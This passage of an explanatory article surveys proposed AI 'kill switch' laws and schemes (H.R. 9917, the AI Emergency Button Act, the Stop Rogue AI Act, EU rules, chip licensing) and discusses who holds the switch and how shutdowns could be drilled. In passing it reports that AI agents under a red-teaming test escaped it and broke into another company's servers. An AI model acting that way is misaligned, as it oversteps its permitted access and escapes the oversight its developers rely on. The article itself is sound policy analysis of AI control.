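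The bill may not cover the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives two reasons. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning tests that deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, and OpenAI's agents were taking such a test. The bill also concerns systems offered to other people, but the model that led the attack had not been released.

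OpenAI could not be sure of winning either argument. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers are hard to describe that way, though the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public. Some exemption is justified, because companies should be free to provoke dangerous behaviour in a sealed test without expecting an emergency order. But an exemption limited to behaviour that stays inside the test would give them that freedom without also covering escapes.

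The bill could also lead to a late response. The secretary could act only after deciding that an incident had occurred, and a company that took the full 15 days to report the July attack would have reported it long after it ended. California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was broader in that it would have required developers to be able to halt training as well as finished models, and operators of large computing clusters to have a shutdown capability too.

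Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours limited regulation, expects officials to misuse the new power or cause unforeseen problems. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) also quotes him warning that companies would do the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. OpenAI built its Control Room without a law requiring it, which partly supports him, but it did so only after its agents had broken into another company.

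Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, has proposed a simpler law, the AI Emergency Button Act. Anybody selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to give it an off switch, and the company would decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would need a switch for software that analyses prescriptions, and suggested a committee to study the risks. Kennedy thought another study would only cause delay.

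Another bipartisan bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for identifying agents, tracing their builders and revoking their access, according to Giella. The bill addresses how to find out whose agent to stop, a problem the other two bills largely ignore.

None of these bills had become law by early December. Lieu wants H.R. 9917 passed before this Congress ends on 3 January, but it is still in committee. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. To override a veto, Democrats would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted.

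### Who holds the switch, and who tests it

The schemes differ in who would operate the switch and who could insist on its use.

| Scheme | Who operates the switch | Who can insist on its use | Testing before an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (a bill) | The AI company | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after an incident | None required; officials check only after an order |
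| EU stop button | People appointed by the organisation using the system | No public authority | The supplier assesses its oversight measures in writing |
| EU model recall | The developer | The European Commission | No shutdown drill required |
| Chip licence (a proposal) | The chip, automatically | Whoever issues the licences | Each renewal tests the check, but not a mass refusal |
| Nvidia Sentry | Software following the operator's rules | The data centre's operator | Up to the operator |

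A company knows its own systems and can act fastest, but it may refuse to shut them down. A government can overrule the company but depends on it for information and to carry out the order. Licensing chips avoids that dependence because a chip stops automatically without a valid licence, but this gives the issuer enormous power. Kennedy's bill would not help if the company were unwilling, because the company would both hold the switch and decide whether to use it.

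*The Law of Stop* recommends dividing responsibility for stopping an AI agent. Companies would have a duty to maintain a way to stop the agent at every point they control, from the model to the servers. A public authority would have emergency power over the infrastructure, and independent evaluators would have a right to the evidence. The paper also recommends backup arrangements in case a stop fails. This approach would suit an agent spread over several companies much better than a single off switch, but somebody would have to coordinate the companies, probably within hours.

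Practice matters because people may not use even a simple switch. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without anyone pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. Ordering the shutdown of an AI service would take expertise and permission, which pressing the button did not, and the people giving the order would be under far more pressure to wait.

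A company could run a drill without shutting down a whole service. It could cut off one region's access to a model, move the customers there to an older version and time both steps. A licensing authority could refuse to renew the licenses for a few hundred chips whose owners had agreed to take part. Under H.R. 9917, the Homeland Security Department would have to consider requiring companies to be able to move essential work to a backup, but the bill does not require them to rehearse the move.
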